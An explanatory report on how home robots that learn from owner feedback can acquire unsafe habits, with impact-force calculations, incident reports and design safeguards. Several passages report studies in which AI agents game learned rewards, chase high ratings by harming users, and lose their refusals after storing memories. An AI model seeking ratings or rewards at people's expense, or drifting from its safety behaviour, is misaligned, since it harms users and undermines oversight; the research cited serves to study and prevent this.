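In the feeding task, nearly all the movements in the comparisons approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backward, toward the face, almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the backward movement itself, using the signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The policy trained on this reward carried the spoon toward the head and even behind it. The learned reward gave this policy a score of 277, compared with 124 for the policy that fed the person properly, which shows that the policy had been trained successfully on a faulty reward.

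Policy training makes such errors worse because it searches for the behavior with the highest score, which may be very different from anything people compared. High accuracy on new comparisons offers little protection if they come from the same range of situations. A maker could test a tea robot on thousands more choices by people who live alone and get an excellent result without learning whether the robot is safe around toddlers.

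The 2024 paper *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* looks at where this ambiguity comes from and connects the problem to an older example from the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such an ambiguity in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in every comparison for a given task the larger cube had the same color, so the choices could not show whether size or color mattered. On the picking task, the standard method identified the preferred movement 98% of the time with the original colors but 54% after the researchers swapped them. When the method learned from camera images, its accuracy dropped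 from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly following color.

However, on a pushing task with the same ambiguity, the standard method still scored 99% after the color swap when it worked from numerical descriptions of the scene. The choices fit both explanations equally well in both tasks, so something other than the feedback must have determined which one the method learned. A household can't easily find out in advance which explanation its robot will learn in such a case.

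Increasing the number of choices from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the standard method, but adding stated reasons helped much more. With two tasks trained together, accuracy on picking after the color swap was 60% without reasons and 82% with the reason "the cube is larger". With reasons and 2,000 choices per task, it reached 91%. This fits the likelihood argument, because a reason can distinguish between explanations that the choices cannot. But a program wrote the reasons in these simulations, and an owner who has never pictured a child in the kitchen is unlikely to say "fast, because I'm alone".

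### A feature the robot does not represent

Sometimes the owner does react to the hazard and the robot still learns the wrong lesson. Suppose the owner pushes the robot's hand away from the toddler's face. The software tracks speed, height and how far the mug tilts, but not distance to people. The push happens to lower the hand by five centimetres, so the robot learns to carry mugs lower, where a toddler can reach them more easily.

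Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this mistake on a real robot arm in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). In their opening example, a woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot accounts only for its distance from the table, so it learns to move closer to the table.

In the first experiment, 12 people each pushed a robot arm that was carrying a cup. They tried to correct its distance from the table, its distance from themselves or the angle of the cup. The researchers then fed the recorded pushes to software from which they had removed the feature the person was trying to correct. The pushes still changed the remaining features appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences that nobody had.

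In the second experiment, also with 12 people, some runs used software that first checked whether a push was relevant to the features the robot represented. If a much gentler push could have produced the same change in those features, the person had probably meant something else, so the software learned less from the push. With this version, the robot stayed significantly closer to the motion participants wanted when they corrected something it did not represent, and the two versions performed about equally well when it did. The participants were between 18 and 30 and mostly had technical backgrounds, so the results may not apply to a frail owner whose pushes are weak or unsteady.

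*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, a 2020 extension of this work, explains why a robot can't protect itself by tracking how uncertain it is. The software calculates which of its explanations is most likely, without checking whether any of them is right. If its only explanations are "likes mugs low" and "likes mugs high", repeated pushes can make it almost certain of one, even though the owner doesn't care how high the mug is. Ignoring an irrelevant push avoids the false lesson, but the robot still learns nothing about the child.

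### Feedback credited to the wrong movement

The last half metre of the fast handover takes half a second, so an owner who needs a full second to notice the danger and shout "stop" will shout after the mug has arrived. If the software applies the penalty to whatever the robot did in the half second before the shout, it penalizes holding the mug still rather than the decision to move fast with a child in the room.

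*DQN-TAMER*, a 2018 paper on learning from "good" and "bad" signals, found that human feedback could make existing learning methods perform worse if they treated it as immediate.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) examines what happens when people take over from a robot late. If a supervisor grabs the controls just before a robot hits a tree, the correction shows the robot how to recover at the last moment but not how to stay on the path. In a test with a simulated humanoid and a program acting as the supervisor, training on late interventions led to about three times as many early terminations as training on an equally large set of prompt ones (6.7 against 2.1).

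Labeling a longer stretch of movement before each intervention as bad is not a simple solution. When Zhu and colleagues did this for the previous 30 time steps, the result was poor, probably because some of the actions in that window were good.

Even without a delay, a robot's failure can be blamed on the wrong action if the feedback covers too much at once. An owner who says "that was bad" after the tea has arrived is giving feedback on a whole attempt. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, a November 2026 paper, tested software agents that revise a robot's policy after failures. In a task of hanging up a tool, an agent with feedback on whole attempts kept attributing the failures to the final reaching movement and rewriting it. The revised policy succeeded in only 7% of new trials. When the agent received a record of what had changed at each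 step, it found an earlier error, and success rose to 90%.

### Silence read as approval

If an owner could have stopped the robot but didn't, the owner may have been content, but we can infer this only if the owner knew what the robot was about to do. In *MILE* (2025), the intervention model behind the earlier calculation, the owner decides whether to step in based on what they expect the robot to do, and that expectation can be wrong.

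With the same numbers and an effort of 1 point to intervene, an owner who expects the robot to slow down near the toddler sees no benefit in stepping in. The owner therefore intervenes with a probability of only 0.16, even if the robot is about to move fast. Software that assumes the owner foresaw the fast handover would then count the owner's inaction as approval.

In Zhu and colleagues' driving experiments, people supervised a simulated car on a four-lane highway and took over more than 2,200 times. They often reacted late, sometimes because they were waiting to see whether the car would recover. One of the five learning methods treated situations well away from any intervention as good. It produced the fastest car, but every test run ended in a crash, on the wrong side of the road or off it. That car covered 130 units of distance on average. A car trained with a method that accounted for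 the delays averaged 928 units, and 34% of its runs ended early.

Zhu and colleagues point out that supervisors may also become less attentive as a policy improves, because they trust it to correct small mistakes. If this happens at home, the owner of a robot that has served tea well for months would watch it less closely and correct it less often.

Even a well-timed stop rules out one behavior without showing the robot what to do instead. In a simulation in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026), a supervisor stopped a landing craft whenever it descended too quickly near the ground. A policy trained only to avoid being stopped learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

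Pronovost and colleagues show mathematically that the range of policies that avoid every stop depends on how informative the stops are. If the supervisor stops every departure from the ideal behavior, only the ideal policy avoids all stops. If the supervisor objects to just one action in one situation, many policies remain, and many of them are bad. For the tea robot, these could include slowing down near the toddler, but also handing the toddler's parent a mug at full speed while the owner is in another room.

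The method chooses among the remaining policies by staying close to the one the robot started with. This worked well across a range of intervention strategies, provided the starting policy contained useful information about the task. Staying close to the starting policy also means that a robot sold with a habit of moving too fast near children might keep doing so wherever nobody stopped it.

### Daily convenience and rare accidents

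A fast handover saves the owner a little time every morning, but it may not cause an accident for years. Suppose it earns 1 point more than a slow one, as in the earlier reward function, and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of scalding someone. With one fast handover a day, the chance of no scald in a year is (1 - 1/5,000)^365, or about 93%. If the penalty for a scald is 10,000 points, the expected penalty is 2 points per fast handover, twice the benefit. Yet in about 93% of homes, a robot that learns only from its own experience will have received the extra point 365 times that year without receiving the penalty.

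These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would hold for any rare, serious harm. In 10,000 such homes, there would be around 730 scalds a year. Rare failures also add up in a single robot. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) note in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will still make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Most of those mistakes will harm nobody, so they may not generate any feedback.

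People also seem to give more feedback about slowness than about other faults. In the *Q-OIL* (2026) experiments, eight people with remote-control experience supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and only 52 to 70% of their corrections were better for the task than what the robot would have done. The simulation had no toddler nearby and no risk of burns, and people might watch more carefully in a real kitchen. Still, an impatient owner waiting for tea will probably correct a slow robot more often than one that passes slightly too close to a guest.

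### Preferences carried over to other objects and rooms

Learning would be of little use if the owner had to teach the robot about every mug separately. Generalization avoids this, but it also extends the preference for speed from mugs to scissors, or from the kitchen to the top of the stairs.

The closest experimental evidence comes from language-model agents in a simulated household. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents complete harmless household tasks and store short notes on how they had done them. For each new task, the agent retrieved the three most relevant notes, and the model's weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents a separate set of hazardous instructions and measured how many they carried out.

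All seven models carried out hazardous instructions more often with the notes than without them. The share rose from 21% to 29% for GPT-4o, from 30% to 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25% to 36% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In a related test, the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates returned to roughly their original level. The increase therefore came from the content of the notes and not just from the longer input.

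Zhao and colleagues also examined individual cases in which a safe response had become unsafe. In 37 to 53% of the household cases, depending on the model, the main cause was that the agent had reused a harmless action, such as lighting something, where it was dangerous. Another 19 to 43% came from generic routines such as opening a container and putting something inside.

In the remaining 18 to 39%, the notes had mainly helped the agent produce correctly formatted commands, so it could finish a task it would previously have failed. Part of the increase therefore came from greater competence rather than weaker caution. That distinction matters for judging the agents, but a household still faces a new danger if its robot used to be too clumsy to carry a boiling pan and has now learned how.

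### Small updates that add up

If an owner asks a robot a few times to hand over tea "a bit faster", the speed of the handover can double without any single increase alarming anyone. The owner compares each handover with the previous day's, and a software check that compares each version only with the one before would also find only small changes.

Zhao and colleagues tested their agents every 20 steps as the agents gathered experience. The share of hazardous instructions the agents carried out rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In longer runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline. Retrieving more notes at once also made the agents less safe, although every note was harmless by itself.

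The best-known study of such drift, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), uses "misevolution" to mean an agent's attempts to improve itself that lead to unintended and harmful results. The study tested software agents built on language models, not robots. These agents could change by retraining their model, storing memories, building tools or rearranging the steps of their work.

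To test the effect of memory, researchers had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarize the strategies it had used. They asked it to write malicious code before and after. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. When they told the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to only 66.9%.

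Another test more closely resembles the situation of an owner who rewards convenience. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In one case, a medical agent that had learned that reassurance earned good ratings told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases when they had the history in memory, and in none when they didn't.

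Shao and colleagues found both gradual and sudden declines in safety. When models retrained themselves for 200 steps on problems they had generated, their safety scores fell steadily. In a simulated customer-service job of 100 rounds, the agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. A few rounds earlier, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. A home robot might also change its habits suddenly after its owner praises a single action very enthusiastically.

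### Safety skills lost while new ones are learned

A neural network uses the same weights for many skills, so training it on a new skill can damage an old one unless the training data still includes the old one. Engineers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the tea robot arrived with a learned tendency to slow down near small children, and was then retrained every month on recordings from a home with no small children. Training on those recordings would not penalize the robot for losing that tendency, and the owner would not notice the loss.

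Shao and colleagues observed something like this in an agent that operates a computer. After training itself, the agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), the share of risky tasks in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

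For robots, the evidence is mixed. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, write that training a vision-language model to control a robot often weakens its existing abilities to reason and to understand images and text. A robot might then move more skillfully but be worse at recognizing that the person by the table is a toddler. The researchers avoided the problem by describing movements in ordinary words and training only a small adapter.

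*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports more stability. Robots that start from such models are therefore less likely to forget on a large scale, but they could still lose a rarely used precaution, and the loss might go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing self-improving humanoid systems do not explicitly prevent updates from removing safety-critical abilities. They propose measuring a safety-regression rate alongside the usual measures of learning and forgetting.

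### What carries over from software agents to robots

The misevolution results probably apply best to robots that store their owner's preferences as text. A note that acting quickly worked well could influence such a robot much as stored notes influenced the agents in these experiments. The effect of ratings could carry over too, since an owner's praise also measures satisfaction rather than safety.

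These numbers cannot be used to estimate how much a robot's physical safety would decline, because refusing to write malicious code is a different skill from keeping a hot mug away from a face. Zhao and colleagues' household existed only as text, so their agents never had to judge a distance or control a force. Robots can also have speed limits and protective stops that work independently of the language model. But a robot can do harm through movement alone, even when its instruction, such as a request for tea, contains nothing a language model would recognize as dangerous.

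Surveys have not filled this gap. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* found that the reported declines in safety all came from text and code, except for the computer-use agent. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists misevolution as a risk for robots, but relies on Shao and colleagues for evidence that safety declines. The robot research it cites there shows machines acquiring skills beyond their training, which is a reason for caution but does not demonstrate harm.

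Another difference is that many of these agents learned from their own results without human involvement, whereas a robot's owner is present and can object. The protection this gives depends on whether the owner notices the hazard, and in the tea example there was nothing to notice until the toddler came.

### Feedback that removes hazards

Owner feedback can also make a robot safer than its factory settings. Suppose a robot moves fast by default and the owner's frail father lives in the home. Each time the father is near, the owner asks the robot to slow down. The owner gives this feedback in the situation where speed matters, so its likelihood ratio is well away from 1 and the robot can learn from it quickly. A robot that could not learn would keep startling the father until the maker changed the default.

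Bıyık reports that preferences from people wearing a powered lower-body exoskeleton helped tune its walking pattern for their comfort and safety. The wearers were well placed to judge because they felt every step. In the highway simulation, 34% of runs ended early with Zhu and colleagues' method, compared with 85% when the software simply imitated the supervisors' driving. The same late human interventions had helped produce the fast car that always failed, so the harm came largely from how the software interpreted them.

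A robot can also apply lessons about caution too broadly. When Zhao and colleagues' agents also stored examples of refusing harmful tasks, they became safer but completed fewer harmless tasks. A robot that learned to move slowly around the father might bring everyone's tea slowly. That is much better than scalding someone, but the owner is likely to respond by asking the robot to go faster.

### Whether such accidents have happened

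The evidence for these failures comes from simulations, software tests and supervised laboratory sessions. It shows that ordinary feedback can teach a robot the wrong lesson, but it doesn't show how often these robots injure people in homes or whether a habit taught by an owner has already hurt someone.

There has been little opportunity for such accidents so far, because few homes have a robot that is strong enough to injure a person and also changes how it moves in response to its owner. Rachman and colleagues write that most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines and that more versatile ones remain unreliable.

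If an accident occurred, investigators could not determine its cause from the injury alone. A mug carried at 1.0 metre per second spills the same way whether that speed was set at the factory, changed by a fleet update or learned from months of requests for faster tea. Investigators would need a record of the robot's earlier speeds and of the feedback that changed them.

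## How a learned preference changes speed, force and the risk of injury

When the owner's requests raise the tea robot's hand speed from 0.5 to 1.0 metre per second, the hand's kinetic energy quadruples, because it grows with the square of speed. Whether a collision would hurt anyone also depends on which part of the body the hand hits, whether that part can move away, and how much of the robot's mass moves with the hand.

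### Brief impacts and clamping

In a brief impact, the robot hits someone who is free to recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. In clamping, a wall, table or floor stops the body part from moving away, and the robot may keep pressing.

How hard a blow is depends on more than the weight of the body part it hits. A knock on the forearm also moves the upper arm and shoulder a little, so engineers use an effective mass, which includes everything that takes part in the collision. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) gives an average man's forearm, which weighs about 1.4 kg, an effective mass of 2 kg. A thigh weighs about 10 kg but has an effective mass of 75 kg, because a standing person's leg cannot swing back freely.

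The robot's hand has an effective mass too. A common approximation is half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the whole mass of whatever it is carrying. An arm with 7 kg of moving parts carrying a 0.5 kg mug of tea has an effective mass of 4 kg.

The force of a collision also depends on how stiff the body part is. A stiffer part stops the robot's hand over a shorter distance, so the force is higher. Pressing one millimetre into an adult's abdomen takes about 10 newtons (N), the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Pressing in the same distance takes 25 N at the chest and 150 N at the forehead.

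### Limits based on pain

A contact limit is the highest force or pressure a robot may apply to a given part of the body. The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's 2025 standard for industrial robot systems contains the same limits.

The specification bases its force limits on pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it started to hurt. Tissue tolerates more force for a short time, so the specification doubles the limits for brief impacts, except those to the skull, forehead and face.

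Pain generally starts before injury, so a robot that slightly exceeds one of these limits will probably hurt somebody without injuring them.

### The highest safe speed

A robot can directly control how fast it moves, but not how hard it will hit someone. To convert a force limit into a speed limit, Zanella and colleagues model the collision as two masses, the robot's hand and the body part, with a spring between them that represents the tissue.

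The hand arrives at speed v and compresses the tissue until both masses move at the same speed. By then the tissue has absorbed an energy of ½μv², where μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective masses of the body part (m_H) and the robot (m_R):

μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

A spring with stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

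v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for 12 body regions. For an adult's chest, the force limit is 140 N for sustained contact and therefore 280 N for a brief impact. Its stiffness is 25 N per millimetre, or 25,000 N per metre, and its effective mass is 40 kg. With the tea robot's mass of 4 kg, the reduced mass μ is 3.64 kg, and the highest speed is 280 / √(3.64 × 25,000) = 0.93 metres per second.

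At the original handover speed of 0.5 metres per second, the peak force would have been about 151 N, well within this limit. The owner's requests have raised the speed to 1.0 metre per second, which increases the force to 302 N, about 8% over the limit.

The same calculation gives very different results for other parts of the body:

| Adult body part | Force limit, sustained / brief (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Highest speed, brief impact (m/s) | Highest speed, clamped (m/s) |
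|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 / 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.26 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 / 440 | 50 | 75 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Chest | 140 / 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Skull and forehead | 130 / 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Face | 65 / 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

During a handover, the robot is most likely to bump into the owner's hand, which is free to move. The speed limit for this kind of contact is 1.42 metres per second, so the owner could take tea from the faster robot every day without ever having a painful collision.

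The original handover was already too fast for contact with the face. It would have produced 198 N, three times the limit, and was safe only because nobody's face was in the way. The faster handover would produce 396 N, six times the limit, so the owner's feedback made an existing hazard worse.

The speeds in the last column are calculated as if the body part cannot move, as Zanella and colleagues recommend for clamping. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for sustained contact but still assumes that the body part can recoil. This assumption hardly changes the permitted speed for the chest, but for a hand trapped against a table it would allow 0.71 metres per second instead of 0.26. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk of clamping, especially for the neck, arms and hands.

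### The same speed with a kettle or scissors

A robot that learns to move fast while carrying a mug can apply that preference to other objects, but the safe speed depends on the object. If the robot carries a 2 kg kettle instead of the mug, its effective mass rises to 5.5 kg and the speed limit for a brief impact with an adult's chest falls from 0.93 to 0.80 metres per second.

Scissors are a bigger problem than the mug because they concentrate force on a small area. *GentleHumanoid* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) cites a pressure limit of 120 N per square centimetre for the chest, which doubles to 240 N per square centimetre for a brief impact. If the tip of the scissors touches a tenth of a square centimetre, the permitted force is 24 N. With the same effective mass as for the mug, the speed limit drops to 0.08 metres per second. This is a rough estimate, since the model treats tissue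 as a simple spring and does not account for a point piercing the skin.

The effective mass is also an approximation. Zanella and colleagues note that the real value changes with the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. The standard formula often overestimates the mass, which makes the speed limit lower than necessary, but in some postures it underestimates the mass, which makes the limit too high.

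If a robot cannot tell which body part it might hit, it has to move slowly enough to be safe for the face. For a Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight research arm, the calculated limit is about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. The arm could move more than ten times as fast if it reliably recognized less sensitive body parts and ruled out clamping.

At 0.10 metres per second, a robot carrying tea would take five seconds to cover the last half metre, and many owners would ask it to go faster. Makers therefore have a good reason to let robots speed up when their cameras detect no face nearby. But a robot that fails to recognize a toddler would then move too fast near the child.

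### A toddler in place of an adult

The 100 people in the Mainz study were all adults, so the resulting limits can't be adapted for toddlers just by entering a smaller mass. Changing the head mass to 2.7 kg, that of a child crash-test dummy's head, and keeping the adult values for everything else raises the speed limit for the face from 0.16 to 0.19 metres per second, because a lighter head recoils more easily. But sudden recoil can itself strain the neck and brain, and the adult force limit may be too high for a child.

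A person's height also affects where a robot hits them. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into two dummies, one representing a man 1.8 metres tall and the other a child aged three to five, 1.0 metre tall and weighing 15 kg. In one test, the robot hit the child dummy's chest 57 centimetres above the floor, roughly the height of an adult's knee. It hit the adult dummy in the lower legs.

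A tea robot holding a mug at adult thigh height could have a toddler's face in front of it. For a brief impact, the speed limit for an adult's thigh is 1.01 metres per second, about six times the limit for an adult's face. A robot that inferred the body part from height alone could apply the thigh limit to the toddler's face, even if its measurements were correct.

The crash tests used robots weighing 60 kg, or 133 kg with a passenger. At 3.1 metres per second, the child dummy's head injury score corresponded to a 14% probability of serious injury. At that speed, the estimated probability of serious chest injury was 32% with the lighter robot and 51% with the heavier one. At 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, the researchers found no significant risk of serious head or chest injury from the impact itself.

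That is somewhat reassuring about the tea robot, which moves at 1.0 metre per second and has a much lower effective mass. In the researchers' simulations, extra mass made little difference above 20 kg, but the risk was considerably lower when the mass was below 10 kg. However, the dummy could not show internal head injuries such as concussion.

The simulations predicted that a blow to the head at 0.15 metres per second could give a child under 18 kg a concussion. This seems too pessimistic, since small children often bump their heads at higher speeds while playing. The speed should not serve as a precise threshold, but the dummy's low injury scores do not rule out concussion.

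The fall after a collision can cause worse injuries than the collision itself. In 7 of 14 trials by Paez-Granados and Billard, the child dummy's head hit the concrete floor hard enough to put the estimated probability of serious injury above 50%. They found this danger at both low and high collision speeds. A dummy cannot try to keep its balance, so the tests do not show how often a real toddler would fall.

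### Hot tea

The contact formula covers bruising and pain from a blow, but not burns. A speed limit alone doesn't make it safe for a robot to carry hot tea, because a toddler can pull the mug out of a stationary robot's hand and get scalded.

Speed still affects how likely the tea is to spill. If the robot brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.5 centimetres to stop from 0.5 metres per second and 10 centimetres to stop from 1.0. To stop from 1.0 metres per second in a tenth of a second, it has to brake at 10 metres per second squared. Steady braking at that rate would tilt the surface of the tea by about 45 degrees, enough to spill a full mug.

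A robot that carries tea quickly because it has learned that its owner prefers speed has fewer options when a child appears in its path. A protective stop that prevents a collision could throw tea toward the child. Stopping more gently keeps the tea in the mug but needs more distance.

### When force is adjustable

What happens after the first impact depends on whether the robot's arm yields or keeps pushing. GentleHumanoid, a control policy from Stanford University, makes a humanoid's arms yield. Lu and colleagues tested it on the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree.

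GentleHumanoid controls a robot's arm by imitating a spring that pulls the arm toward its target position. If someone blocks the arm, the gap between the arm and its target grows, and so does the pull. GentleHumanoid caps this pull at a chosen force. Training exposes the policy to simulated pushes and pulls under different caps, and reduces its reward when the contact force is far above the current cap. The cap is also an input to the policy, so a user can change it without retraining the robot.

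The force setting ranges from 5 to 15 N and is usually 10 N. Lu and colleagues pulled on the robot's wrist with a force gauge, and at the 10 N setting the arm gave way at around 10 N. A standard movement controller needed 24.6 N, and one trained to withstand strong outside forces needed 51.1 N. With both of these controllers, the robot's torso moved instead of its arm, which often threw the robot off balance.

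All these forces are well below the 140 N limit for sustained contact with an adult's chest, so a preference learned on a scale that ends at 15 N is unlikely to be dangerous. But another maker could offer a wider range of forces for work that needs more strength, such as scrubbing a pan or lifting a box. If the owner often asks for more pressure while the robot scrubs pans, and the robot stores this as a general preference, it might also push harder when a guest gets in the way of its arm.

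Too little force can also be dangerous. Lu and colleagues recommend firmer settings for helping someone stand up from a chair. An owner who likes a very soft touch might teach the robot to yield easily, and a frail visitor who leans on its arm could then fall.

The cap is also less precise on a real robot than in theory. Lu and colleagues saw the force occasionally exceed it by 1 to 3 N, and they suggest adding touch sensors. The policy has learned to respect the cap, so the cap alone is not an independently enforced safety function.

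A gentle force setting would also do little to reduce the initial impact. In the spring model, the force peaks about 19 milliseconds after the tea robot hits an adult's chest. GentleHumanoid's policy issues a new command every 20 milliseconds, so the worst of the impact could be over before the policy responds. If an owner chooses a gentle force but a fast handover, the robot will still hit hard.

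### Falls and stored energy

A humanoid can also injure someone by falling over. The Unitree G1 is 1.27 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to the news site ForkLog. If its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, the fall releases around 200 joules, compared with the roughly 1.8 joules an adult's chest would absorb in the faster tea handover. Only part of the robot's energy would go into a person underneath, but a small part would be enough to exceed the contact limits. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 6 metres per second.

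Cutting the power to a standing humanoid can make it fall, because it needs its motors to keep its balance, whereas an arm bolted to a table can lock its joints and stay where it is. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that recent work on physical safety includes control methods for coping with falls and hardware failures.

Owner feedback could make a robot more likely to fall, even if the owner never mentions balance. A robot that learns to walk faster, reach farther or carry more shopping at once may be less able to steady itself when a child bumps into it.

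Energy can also build up while a robot appears to be still. A raised arm can drop, and an arm that someone is blocking may shoot forward when the person steps aside. A springlike controller without a force cap pushes harder the farther the arm is from its intended position. Zanella and colleagues warn that even a robot with a limited amount of stored energy can release it in a dangerous burst, so the rate of release needs a limit as well.

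### Injuries and allegations so far

In June 2026, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked a small boy in the stomach at a show in China's Xinjiang region. The boy doubled over and fell but was not seriously injured (Prada, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*).

In *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, Lim (2026) reports that a robot was performing a spinning kick when a boy leaned in close. Lim adds that such robots can perform complicated programmed movements but are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them. The AI Incident Database's *Robotics* page mentions martial-arts moves near children "without clear barriers".

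It is less clear who was controlling the robot. The Russian state outlet RT en Español, in *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), reports the boy's parents as saying that staff were operating it and it was not autonomous. None of these accounts suggests that an owner's feedback had taught the robot to kick. A barrier or a reliable protective stop could have prevented the injury whether a program or an operator triggered the kick.

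Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N. This figure may come from confusing the kick's force with the torque of the robot's joints, which Prada gives as over 100 newton metres. If 100 N were correct, the kick would have been below the adult limit of 220 N for a brief impact to the abdomen, and the boy's reaction would be a reason to doubt that adult limits protect children.

Other incidents involved performances or tests. In March 2026, a dancing humanoid veered toward spectators in Shaanxi province and allegedly struck a boy in the face, according to Complex's *Humanoid Robot Accidentally Slaps Boy During Public Demo in China*. In December 2025, a G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer and caused him pain, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). These incidents show that small humanoids can hurt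 people, but not how often, because videos of kicks spread more widely than videos of uneventful performances.

In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at the California humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court, alleging that it had fired him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false. If his account is right, a malfunction caused the gash, not anything an owner had taught the robot.

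## Design measures that keep owner teaching within safe limits

A maker can set a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on the robot's speed, force, distance and actions that owner feedback cannot change. Within those limits, the robot can adapt its behavior to the owner's feedback. An owner who lives alone can reasonably decide how fast the robot brings tea, but how fast it may move a mug past a toddler's face is a different kind of decision, because someone other than the owner could get hurt.

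As an optimization problem, this is:

maximize R(π), subject to risk(π) ≤ c

R(π) is the reward the owner's feedback assigns to a policy π, risk(π) is the estimated chance that the policy injures someone, and c is a cap that the maker fixes before sale.

A cap offers stronger protection than a penalty inside the reward function, because it rules out fast handovers however heavily the robot learns to weigh time. Suppose the robot loses 3 points for any handover above 0.93 metres per second, the limit for a brief impact with an adult's chest. The earlier reward function deducts 2 points per second, so the handover at 1.0 metre per second gains 1 point but loses 3, and the robot avoids it. But if repeated complaints about slowness raise the deduction to 8 points per second, the same handover gains 4 points and still loses only 3, so the robot chooses it.

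The cap works only if the risk estimate accounts for who is in the room. A maker that assumes an adult living alone might approve 0.9 metres per second everywhere. A better envelope would allow the robot that speed only when it has good evidence that no one else is near, and otherwise hold it to 0.16 metres per second, the calculated limit for an adult's face, or lower for a child.

Some research systems already have part of this structure. The decision trees of Shankar and colleagues can only select from a fixed set of settings, and the planner that carries out the choice keeps the robot's movement within safe limits. If a user asks the robot to go as fast as possible, it uses the setting the maker has defined as "high".

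Li and colleagues separate preferences from physical constraints in their household planner because only preferences vary between people. A simulator reports collisions or a collapsing pile of objects, the owner reports what they dislike, and the planner revises its plan until it satisfies both. However, both kinds of feedback reach the same language model as text, so nothing outside the model enforces the separation. The constraints also mostly concern whether a plan will work, not whether it could injure someone.

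### A filter between the policy and the motors

A run-time safety filter enforces the envelope while the robot moves. It receives each command from the policy, checks it against a limit and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest command that passes. A common check uses a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the robot is from the limit. It is positive inside the envelope and zero at the edge. The filter accepts a command only if

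dh/dt + a h ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is how quickly h changes and a is a positive constant. The robot may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it gets closer. Even if it always moves as fast as the condition allows, h shrinks in proportion to e^(−at) and never reaches zero.

In the tea example, suppose the robot's hand must stay at least 0.2 metres from anyone's face, so h is the distance to the nearest face minus 0.2. If the toddler stands still and the hand approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ a h. If the toddler also walks toward the hand at 0.5 metres per second, the gap closes faster and the condition becomes v ≤ a h − 0.5. With a = 2 per second, the filter allows these speeds:

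| Distance from hand to face (m) | h (m) | Highest approach speed, toddler still (m/s) | Highest approach speed, toddler approaching (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.2 | −0.3 (the hand must back away) |

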